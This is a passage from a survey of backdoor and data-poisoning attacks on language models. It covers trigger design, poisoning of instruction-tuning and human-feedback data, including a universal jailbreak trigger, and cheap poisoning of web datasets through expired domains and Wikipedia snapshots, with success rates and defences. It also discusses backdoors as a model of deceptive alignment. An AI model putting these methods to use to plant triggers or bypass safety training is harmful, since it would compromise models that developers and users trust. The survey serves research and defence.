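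Yang and colleagues' own attack requires three words to appear together and trains the model to ignore any two of them. The false trigger rate fell to between 4.1% and 10.3%, and the detection rate was at most 6.7%. The attacker can write a new sentence around the three words each time, as with TrojanLM.

Avoiding false alarms made the backdoor less durable in one test. After a user fine-tuned the model on film reviews, a backdoor prepared on Amazon reviews still had an ASR of 94.2%, but one prepared on Yelp reviews had only 40.2%. The sentence trigger stayed at about 96% in both cases. Yang and colleagues think that a large model retains a fixed sentence more easily than a combination of separate words. They also note that the Amazon data contain many more film reviews than the Yelp data.

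Triggers based on grammar or style can also go off by accident. Sentences that open with "when" or "if" may be rare in one set of film reviews but are common elsewhere, so a backdoor that responds to them could activate often in emails or news reports. Biblical phrasing is less likely to appear by chance, but it would be more noticeable to a moderator.

### Clean-label attacks on text

The attacks based on structure, synonyms and style all mislabel their poisoned training examples. A negative review rewritten in biblical English is still negative but is labeled "positive". The annotators who failed to spot altered texts were judging only the writing. Someone checking whether the labels matched the texts would have had a much better chance of finding them.

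Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, created poisoned examples that do not contain the trigger phrase, so searching the training data for the phrase does not find them. Adding 50 such examples to a sentiment classifier's training data made it often label texts mentioning "James Bond" as positive. The attacker has to compute the examples from a model's gradients, which takes more work than inserting a word. The defences they propose lower accuracy or require people to check more data.

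Gan and colleagues kept the training labels correct in what they call a triggerless backdoor attack. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023), the attack creates poisoned examples by replacing words with synonyms, using an automated search to choose among the many possible combinations. It aims to change the label the model gives to a particular text, which the attacker leaves untouched. In the NIST taxonomy this is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor, because no feature can be added to other inputs to change their labels. An attacker with a new target would presumably have to prepare new examples and get them into the training data.

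Large language models later made it easier to write clean-label poison in a chosen style. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) found that a distinctive style, such as biblical English, may work better as a trigger but also makes the poisoned texts easier to spot as outliers. An attacker can look for a style in between. According to the paper, grammar and perplexity are unreliable measures of naturalness, because flawless sentences can look odd in a dataset of hastily typed comments.

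### Does the rewritten text mean the same?

An attacker who wants to get an insult past a filter needs the rewritten text to still be an insult. If rewriting changes the meaning, the attack success rate (ASR) may include cases that are useless to the attacker.

All three kinds of rewriting sometimes fail this test. The synonym attack changed "years" to "weeks" in a report on a legal dispute, and "stock options" to "load keys". The biblical rewriter changed "stunning lyrical work" to "a mighty work of the lord", which is still praise but no longer sounds like a film review. In their common evaluation, Cui and colleagues also found that restructuring a sentence changed its meaning more than inserting a word did.

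*Mind the Style of Text!* reports a separate experiment with adversarial examples that tested whether rewriting preserves sentiment. Annotators compared film reviews before and after rewriting, and judged that only 49.5% kept their original sentiment, compared with 43% for the paraphrasing model used in *Hidden Killer*. Rewrites in the backdoor attacks probably keep the sentiment more often, because the experiment selected rewrites that had fooled a clean classifier, and a rewrite that reverses the sentiment is likely to do that. The results still show that the rewriting models do not reliably preserve meaning.

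Shen and colleagues' comparison with clean models is a stronger objection to the style attack than to the sentence-structure attack. Most of the style attack's ASR on film reviews did not depend on a backdoor, while the backdoor accounted for most of the sentence-structure attack's ASR.

### Defences that do not rely on odd words

A defender can try to remove a trigger hidden in sentence structure by rewriting every input. Qi and colleagues tested this against their own syntactic attack by translating film reviews into Chinese and back. On BERT, the attack success rate fell only from 98.2% to 91.6%, while that of a rare-word trigger fell from 100% to 49.9%. Rewriting every review into a common sentence structure lowered the syntactic attack's success rate to 62.0%, but it also lowered a clean model's accuracy from 92.2% to 82.0%. They considered both methods impractical.

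*RAP* (2021) ignores fluency. The defender constructs a word that lowers the model's confidence when added to a clean text. If a text contains a trigger, the model's answer depends so heavily on the trigger that the added word makes little difference. Suppose the word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.70 for an ordinary review, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 for another. The smaller drop makes the second review suspicious, even if it sounds natural. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* describes the size of this change as the anomaly score.

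RAP relies on the trigger overpowering the rest of the text, the same weakness STRIP uses when it blends images. In tests on sentiment and toxic comments, RAP detected attacks better than existing methods that check inputs during use, and required much less computation. But a backdoor that a small change can switch off might escape RAP, as input-aware image backdoors escaped STRIP.

Three years after *Hidden Killer*, *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) still said that no existing defence could handle syntactic triggers, and proposed one designed for them. That claim overlooks the defence in *Hidden Killer* that changes sentence structure, although that defence was too damaging to use.

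Researchers were still using the attack as a test in November 2026. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) includes it alongside an inserted word and a fixed phrase, with 10% of the examples outside the target class poisoned. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) extends style triggers from the small classifiers of 2021 to large language models, where the target behaviour can be a whole piece of writing instead of a label.

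## Poisoned instructions and human feedback, 2023–2024

Most of the text backdoors described so far made a classifier give one wrong label. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, writes free text on almost any subject. A backdoor in a model like it could slant the opinions it gives, add code to the programs it writes or stop it from refusing requests. Developers also train such models on material from many outsiders, any of whom could poison the training data.

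### How a language model becomes an assistant

A pre-trained language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in two stages.

In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, each of which pairs an instruction with a good response. The demonstrations cover many tasks, and the model learns to follow instructions for tasks it has never seen. A large and varied collection is expensive, so developers often use data that other people supply. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI used prompts from its customers, and that anyone was encouraged to contribute to the open collection Super-NaturalInstructions.

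The second stage is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person called an annotator picks the better one. The prompt and the two answers form a preference pair.
2. Developers train a reward model on these pairs. It gives every answer a score.
3. The language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The usual algorithm is PPO, proximal policy optimization.

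If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the reward model's training assumes that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In the third step, the algorithm looks for the version $\pi$ of the language model that maximizes

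$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it was before this step. Without this penalty, the model tends to produce nonsense that happens to score well.

Outsiders can affect the first step by writing prompts, choosing dishonestly between answers, or publishing preference pairs that others download. They have much less control over the third step, where the model generates its own answers and the reward model scores them.

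Direct preference optimization, or DPO, leaves out the separate reward model. It trains the language model on the preference pairs directly, using the model's own probabilities as a score:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training raises this score for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler and more stable than PPO, but it removes a step between the poisoned data and the finished model.

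### One trigger, many tasks

Wan and colleagues tested whether poisoning a few training tasks would also affect others. They instruction-tuned T5, an open model from Google, on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets and poisoned five of them. The trigger was the name "James Bond", which Wallace and colleagues had already used against a single classifier. Wan and colleagues wanted the model to treat any text containing the name as positive.

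They then tested negative texts containing the name, from thirteen tasks absent from the training data. With 100 poisoned examples carrying false labels, a model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. When the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the share was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

The paper became best known for its figure of 100 poisoned examples, but that was about 2% of a small training set. The set had about 5,000 examples in total, from ten datasets with about 500 each.

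A second attack tried to make the model fail at any task, such as translation or summarizing, when the trigger appeared. In the stronger version, accuracy on 119 unseen tasks fell by an average of 39.3 points across the settings tested. Some of that drop was unrelated to the poisoning, because replacing a name in a text can make the reference answer wrong. This alone lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by 8.1 points. The attack also depended on spreading the poisoned examples across many training tasks. When Wan and colleagues put 756 of them into only two tasks, accuracy fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than for the unpoisoned model, but it fell by 43 to 46 points when they spread the same number over 36 tasks.

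Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, poisoned only the instructions. Their attacker contributes instructions to a crowdsourced dataset and leaves the texts and the correct labels alone, which makes this a clean-label attack. They compared it with clean-label versions of older attacks. The table gives the ASR on film reviews with FLAN-T5, Google's instruction-tuned version of T5:

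| Trigger | In the review | In the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Biblical style | 12.3% | 97.1% |
| Sentence structure | 29.7% | 90.9% |
| Fixed sentence | 13.7% | 63.4% |

When poisoned examples are correctly labeled, unlike those used in 2021, style and sentence structure are weak triggers in a review but strong ones in an instruction. Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models attend more to the instruction than to the text that follows it. Their best variant had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 95.4% over four datasets. The abstract gives "over 90%", which is true of the average, but the rate for emotions in tweets was 88.5%.

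A model poisoned on one dataset also gave the attacker's answer on 15 others, whatever the question. Xu and colleagues report that further training on a different dataset did not significantly reduce the attack success rate (ASR), although it fell from 99.3% to 78.9% in one case. The ONION defense lowered the ASR of the best attack variant by less than 4 percentage points on every dataset.

The attack has two weaknesses. The first tenth of a poisoned instruction was enough to activate some of the backdoors, which suggests the same false-trigger problem that Yang and colleagues found with sentence fragments. The attacker also has to control the instruction when the model is in use. In a moderation system, the operator writes the instruction, so someone trying to get an insult past it controls only the comment.

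### Slanted answers on a chosen topic

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a topic and whose target behaviour is an opinion. When a user asks about the topic, the model answers as if the user had added an instruction, such as a request to describe Joe Biden negatively. As with the company names in Kurita and colleagues' experiments, nobody has to tamper with the input, and the users who set off the backdoor are also its victims. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, this is targeted poisoning, because the trigger is what the question is about.

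In one experiment, researchers poisoned the training data of Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama model fine-tuned on about 52,000 demonstrations. A clean Alpaca gave no negative answers to 200 test questions about Biden. With 26 poisoned demonstrations, 26% of the answers were negative. The share rose to 40% with 52 poisoned demonstrations, or 0.1% of the data, and to 44.5% with 520. More poison had little further effect, probably because many of the questions were purely factual or asked for Biden's achievements.

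The effect varied by topic. With 520 poisoned demonstrations, negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, but negative answers about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues think that a model's attitude is harder to change when its pre-training data already contain a lot of argument about the subject. The slant hardly spread to related topics; negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%.

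The poisoned model answered questions on other topics as well as the clean model did. On the chosen topic, GPT-4 rated its answers 5.3 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the clean model's. A developer who tested that topic might notice the drop in quality, but nobody can test every topic.

The same method made the model add a harmless line of code to 39.6% of its Python programs. This behaviour was harder to learn and appeared only once the poisoning rate reached 0.5%. An attacker could try to insert a security flaw instead of the harmless line.

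### Larger models and poisoned instructions

Wan and colleagues warn in their abstract that larger models are increasingly vulnerable. In their first attack, the 3-billion-parameter model did misclassify more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter model. But their second attack hurt the 770-million-parameter model more, lowering its score by 36.9 points, compared with 25.0 for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters.

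The other two studies also found mixed effects of model size. Xu and colleagues usually found higher success rates in their two largest FLAN-T5 models. In Yan and colleagues' tests on models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0% to 40.5%, but the code backdoor worked less well at 13 billion than at 7 billion. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at ignoring the irrelevant line of code. Larger models' greater ability to learn instructions may help a backdoor that resembles a sensible instruction, but may not help one that looks like an error. None of the three studies tested this explanation directly.

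### Filtering the demonstrations

Wan and colleagues' poisoned examples were unusual for their labels, so the model took longer to learn them. A defender can train the model briefly, remove the examples it still gets most wrong, and start again. Removing 6.3% of the data this way eliminated half the poison and lowered the misclassification rate from 92.8% to 35.2%, but it also reduced accuracy by 3 points. A defender who measured the errors after six rounds of training instead of two would have to discard 53.2% of the data to remove the same amount of poison, because by then the model had learned the poisoned examples too.

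Stopping the training after two rounds instead of ten also reduced the misclassification rate to 21.4%, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points.

Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate every demonstration and kept only those with high ratings. A slanted response does not quite fit its instruction, since the hidden request is missing, so it tends to get a lower rating. The filter was strict and kept only about 9,200 of the 52,002 demonstrations. These are the poisoning rates before and after:

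| Target behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 1% | 0.03% |
| Inserted code | 1% | 0.07% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 1% | 0.13% |
| Negative about Biden | 1% | 0.15% |
| Negative about abortion | 1% | 0.70% |
| Positive about abortion | 1% | 0.90% |
| Positive about Biden | 1% | 1.14% |

In the first four cases, the model afterwards behaved about as well as a clean one. In the last case, the filter removed about 80% of the poisoned demonstrations and 82% of the rest, so it was no better than deleting demonstrations at random. Presumably, the rating model scored friendly text about a politician as a good response. The attack still became weaker, perhaps because only about 105 poisoned demonstrations were left.

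Adding clean demonstrations on the same topic also weakened the attack, but a developer would have to guess which topics to cover. Asking the trained model to avoid bias barely reduced the slant in its opinions.

### A first backdoor through a reward model

*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a two-page demonstration that a backdoor could pass from a reward model into a language model. The attacker publishes a poisoned reward model, and a user downloads it to train their own language model. Shi, Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and film reviews, poisoning 10% of the reward model's training data. The trigger, a rare token, made the language model call a negative review positive. The attack success rate was 97.2% in the reward model and 98.4% in the language model trained with it.

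Like earlier attacks, this one aimed to produce a single wrong label, and it was tested on one task with a small model from 2019. The attacker also controlled the reward model and the training procedure, which is far more access than most attackers would have.

### A universal jailbreak from poisoned feedback

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) assumed that the attacker is an annotator who writes some of the prompts and chooses between pairs of answers, but cannot edit the answers or directly alter the model. The attacker wants to implant a trigger that makes the model comply with any request, however harmful. Without the trigger, the model refuses harmful requests as usual. The backdoor would remove the need to search for wording that gets past the safety training, as people who jailbreak chatbots normally have to do.

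Rando and Tramèr could not afford to collect new human feedback, so they altered a public dataset from Anthropic. It contains about 42,500 conversations in which annotators tried to provoke harmful answers and then marked the less harmful of two responses. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

To test a reward model, they measured how often it scored the harmless answer above the harmful one. Without poisoned data, the smaller reward model did so about 73% of the time, a good result on this dataset because people often disagree about such pairs. With 0.5% of the data poisoned (212 conversations), the figure fell to 42.5% when the trigger was present but was 74.5% when it was absent. The choice of trigger made little difference.

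Rando and Tramèr then tested whether the language model acquired the backdoor from the reward model. They gave each trained model 224 prompts with and without the trigger, and used a clean reward model to score how harmful the answers were. They withheld the trigger from the clean reward model, so the trigger could affect the scores only through the answers.

| Poisoned feedback | Reward model accuracy, no trigger | Reward model accuracy, trigger | Backdoor in the final 7-billion model |
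|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

The final model therefore needed more than 2,000 poisoned conversations, about ten times as many as the reward model. The 13-billion-parameter model had the same threshold.

The 0.5% figure is less impressive than it sounds, which is part of the explanation. At 42.5% accuracy, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 57.5% of pairs, which gives the language model only a weak and inconsistent training signal. With more poison, the reward model also became more confident in its wrong choices. Yet accuracy alone cannot explain the threshold, because it barely differed between 4% and 5% poison, and only 5% produced a backdoor.

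The remaining reasons lie in the third step of RLHF, where the attacker can no longer choose the answers. The reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model happens to write one, and it rewards such answers reliably only when the prompt contains the trigger. With more poisoned data, more of these prompts appear in training, so the language model has more chances to learn what earns the reward. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

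Running the third step twice lowered the threshold to 3%, although the resulting backdoor was weaker than with 5% poison. Poisoning only conversations about murder also lowered the threshold to 3%, but the backdoor had little effect on other topics.

RLHF made the backdoor harder to plant but more general. The trigger worked on unfamiliar topics after RLHF, but not when Rando and Tramèr used the same poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning alone.

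They consider 5% probably impractical for a real attacker, who would have to supply one in twenty of the company's annotations. The threshold also assumes that developers reuse the annotators' prompts in the third step and that nobody checks the labels. Both assumptions favour the attacker, and both matched Anthropic's published procedure. Looking for harmful prompts would not reveal the poisoning, because this kind of dataset is supposed to contain them. However, an attacker who could see the target model's answers during data collection might do better than one who works with an old dataset.

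A separate result from Xu and colleagues also suggests that RLHF offers some protection. They poisoned the instructions for two versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The ASR for hate-speech detection was 45.6% in the version that had already gone through RLHF and 83.3% in the version that had not. The difference was smaller for film reviews, at 76.3% against 96.5%. In 2024, *Sleeper Agents* took up the different question of whether safety training removes a backdoor that is already in the model.

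Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned models for others to study, and *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest to find backdoors of this kind.

### Longer answers and favourable mentions

Annotators often cannot write their own prompts, so *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can only mark the wrong answer as preferred. The attack aimed to make the model write longer answers, which cost more because companies charge by the token. Swapping 5% of the preferences in a safety dataset made 73.1% of the answers longer than those of a clean model and raised the average length from 63 to 86 tokens. Carefully selecting which preferences to swap made the attack stronger and less conspicuous. When the attacker instead chose at random among the suitable pairs, 57.1% of the answers were longer and the model became noticeably more harmful.

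They also made a version with a trigger, a common word at the start of a question. It produced longer answers to 70.2% of the questions that began with the word and 54.4% of the others. Two equally wordy models would each give the longer answer about 50% of the time.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker with more freedom, who adds complete preference pairs, including the answers, to a public dataset. The attacker wants the model to mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. The attack has no trigger, so it is poisoning without a backdoor, but it is relevant to how RLHF handles poisoned preferences.

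Poison made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of the other. The poisoned reward models scored the attacker's answers above the originals in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset and the slant. On the smaller dataset, from Anthropic, clean reward models did so 22% of the time on average, and poisoned ones 88%. On the larger dataset, from the discussion site Reddit, clean models already did so 65% of the time, so the poison added only about 25 percentage points. A language model had written the attacker's answers, which may simply have been better than the average Reddit reply.

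Baumgärtner and colleagues used a simpler method than PPO. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on the selected answers. In most experiments, a single round of this at least doubled the number of answers containing the mention the attacker wanted. Reinforcement learning therefore amplified the effect of the poisoning, whereas in Rando and Tramèr's experiments it limited it. The two studies differ in the training method, the model, the target and the attacker's control over the answers, so it is impossible to tell which difference was responsible. A model is probably more likely to produce a friendly remark about a soft drink by chance than a harmful answer it has learned to avoid.

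They also found that using separate data for demonstrations and for training the reward model made the attack less effective. Many developers use the same preference data for both.

### Does DPO need less poison?

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, offer the closest comparison with Rando and Tramèr. They used the same Anthropic data and the same kind of trigger, but trained three models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO. The abstract says that DPO needs only 0.5% poison, against at least 4% for PPO. (Rando and Tramèr themselves put the PPO figure at 5%.)

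The 0.5% applies to an attacker who can select which conversations to poison. With randomly chosen conversations, attacking DPO required poisoning 4% to 5%, about the same as for PPO. To select conversations, the attacker trains a clean copy of the target model and uses it to find the pairs that influence DPO most, which an ordinary annotator could not do. The attacker also has to select pairs for the specific model, because the most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, though Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of theirs.

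The results for Llama 2 also depend on how long the training lasts. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5:

| Poisoned conversations | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, selected | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, random | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 4%, selected | 4.18 | 4.24 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data had almost no effect after two rounds, but after five it did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%. By a second measure, based on a clean reward model, the selected 0.5% was somewhat less harmful than the random 4% even after five rounds.

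DPO is more vulnerable than PPO-based training to an attacker who uses knowledge of the model to choose which examples to poison, but an attacker who chooses at random does not seem to need less poisoned data for DPO. Rando and Tramèr had gained little by selecting the conversations with the largest difference in harmfulness. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two separate learning steps in PPO-based training protect it from such targeted attacks.

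The trigger mattered more than the selection. Without one, making the model generally harmful took about 25% poison even with selected conversations.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) show in *PoisonBench* that the effect of poisoning varies widely between models. They trained 22 open models with DPO on data with 3% poison, so that a trigger would make each model mention a certain company, politician or political issue. They measured the rate of mentions with the trigger minus the rate in a clean model. Averaged over four such targets, this difference ranged from 0.7 points for one model with 9 billion parameters to 81.9 for one with 14 billion. It also varied by target within a single model. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, it was 5.6 points for Tesla and 86.1 for Trump.

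Larger models were again not clearly more resistant. They were generally more vulnerable in the Qwen 2.5 family, but in the Yi 1.5 family the larger model was less vulnerable. The choice of trigger had a greater effect. With Llama 3 and Tesla, using a common question at the end of the prompt as the trigger gave 5.6 points, while using a phrase that did not fit the context gave 93.6. Models learn conspicuous triggers more easily, as the early text classifiers did.

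A second attack, which poisoned 5% of the data, tried to make answers worse in one respect when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness fell substantially in all 22 models, but honesty hardly changed in most of them.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises linearly with it. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but their own curves are evidence against this. For Llama 3 and Tesla, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mention rate by about four, but the starting rate is so low that 1% poison would produce a mention in only about one answer in 400. The fit is also loose for the most vulnerable cases, where the fitted line rises above 100%.

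One study compared DPO with four related methods, but not with PPO. The attack's average effect ranged from 22.7 to 30.0 points across the five methods. A variant designed to tolerate wrong labels did little better than DPO itself.

Another experiment tested triggers that were not in the poisoned data. The poisoned prompts stated that the year was 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones 2022 or 2023. The backdoor also worked for 2026 and 2027 but not for 2020 or 2021, so the models had learned a boundary rather than two particular years. A defender who searches for the exact trigger could overlook the other years that activate the backdoor. Fu and colleagues call the result a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it is in training. That claim goes beyond what the experiment showed, because the attacker chose the boundary and trained the models to respond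 to it.

| Study | Attacker controls | Training | Poison | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and choices | PPO | 5% needed | Harmfulness, scored by a clean reward model |
| Wang and colleagues | Choices only | PPO | 5% used | Share of answers longer than a clean model's |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole preference pairs | Best of 32 answers | 1–4.6% used | Slanted mentions, no trigger |
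| Fu and colleagues | Prompts and preferred answers | DPO | 3–5% used | Mentions, or loss of quality, relative to a clean model |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompts and choices, with a copy of the model | DPO | 4–5% random, 0.5% selected | Harmfulness, scored by GPT-4 and a clean reward model |

Only the first and last rows share a dataset and a target. Three of the studies also ran their main experiments at a fixed rate without looking for the lowest one that would work, so the rates they used may be higher than the rates needed.

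Defences borrowed from image classifiers did badly on poisoned preferences. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried the spectral test that Tran and colleagues introduced in 2018, but it did not separate the poisoned conversations from the clean ones. Neither did grouping the examples by their effect on the weights. Removing the examples that were hardest for the model, which had worked reasonably well for Wan and colleagues, missed most of the poisoned ones. Removing the easiest examples caught about 60% of the poisoned ones when the attacker had selected which to poison, but few when they were chosen at random.

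*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) confirms some of these findings. The paper is mainly about poisoned data that developers adopt because it improves their benchmark scores, but it includes a DPO experiment based on *PoisonBench*. When 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned, both models tested more often gave an unrequested negative opinion in response to questions about AI. The models learned to assign a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answers than to the alternatives, but this only partly carried over to the answers they wrote. Rando and Tramèr had found a similar gap between a reward model and the language model trained with it. DPO has no separate reward model, so a gap between ranking answers and writing them can also arise within a single model.

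## Pretraining poisoning and persistence through safety training, 2023–2026

Annotators who write demonstrations or compare answers affect only the last stages of a language model's training. The model gets most of its data earlier, in pretraining, when it learns to continue text using billions or trillions of tokens, largely copied from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker does not need to be an annotator. But the attacker's text is a tiny part of the pretraining data, and the developer then trains the model further on data the attacker cannot reach. The attack's success therefore depends on how much web text the attacker has to control and whether later training removes what the model learned from it.

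### The price of altering a web dataset

Hundreds of papers had assumed that an attacker could change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether anyone could do it. Their first method is to buy expired domains that image datasets still link to. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, many publishers of large image datasets release only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images themselves. Whoever buys one of the expired domains decides which images later users receive from it, although the captions stay the same.

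For $60 a year, an attacker could buy enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets. In LAION-400M, a collection of 408 million captioned images, that is about 41,000 images. Older datasets were more vulnerable because more of their domains had lapsed. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, which dates from 2021, and at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of faces from 2014. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

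Carlini and colleagues also checked whether people still downloaded these datasets. They bought six expired domains for each dataset, recorded the requests and answered them with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned the domains could have poisoned.

To measure the effect on a model, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the collection) and trained a model on it to match pictures with captions. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen picture 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. Both are targeted poisoning attacks, which change the output for one particular picture, so the results do not show how many images a backdoor would need.

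The second method targets the snapshots of Wikipedia that developers train on, which the site publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is on the page when the snapshot process reaches it stays in that snapshot permanently. The timing is predictable enough that an attacker could alter an estimated 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, according to Carlini and colleagues. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They based the estimates on past editing records and changed nothing on the site. They think such high rates are unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts.

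The risk depends on how much of a model's training data comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT and 4.3% of the data for OLMo, a more recent open language model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) combined the OLMo figure with the 6.5% estimate and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of OLMo's training data through Wikipedia alone.

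Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the first method. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In one collection they found a single match, a domain reseller that answered every request with an advertisement. They found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M.

They told the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now come with a hash for each image, so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. This stops the attack but also discards harmless images. Of 3.3 million images collected in 2018, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, they suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Waiting a day would catch about 90% of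 malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Neither defence works for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare against and no moderators.

### A nearly constant number of documents

Researchers usually stated how much poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safe, because they train on more text and the same percentage therefore means more poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of the training data in their main experiments, or 100 million tokens.

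Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio of data to model size. Larger models were therefore trained on much more clean text, while the number of poisoned documents stayed at 100, 250 or 500.

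With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it did not work. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For a model with $N$ parameters, the poisoned share of the training data is

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{20N}=\frac{21{,}000}{N}$$

which falls as the model grows:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
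| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model learned the backdoor even though the poisoned share of its training data was about 22 times smaller than the smallest model's. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of that data, the attacker would have had to publish about 155,000 documents of this length, rather than the 250 that one person could easily publish.

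The result is robust within the range tested. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, three for each configuration, and gave some of the smaller models half or double the usual amount of clean text. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes.

The trigger, however, only made the model write gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it in a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. An attacker could use it to make a chatbot useless on certain pages, but not to leak data or help anyone do harm. Zhang and colleagues also note that a filter based on perplexity may detect poisoned documents that contain gibberish.

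In one of two further experiments on other behaviours, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters from its halfway point, using poisoned examples to make it switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

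The other experiment fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. But the added examples were all harmless instructions, which do not conflict with the backdoor. The number of examples of the model refusing harmful requests always equalled the number of poisoned examples. Training on many more refusals might give a different result.

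Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because attackers have more places to plant the same few documents in a larger dataset. That seems right for simple behaviours, but applying the 250-document figure to a commercial model, which may train on trillions of tokens, means extrapolating well beyond 260 billion. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread through the data.

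### Safety training and Sleeper Agents

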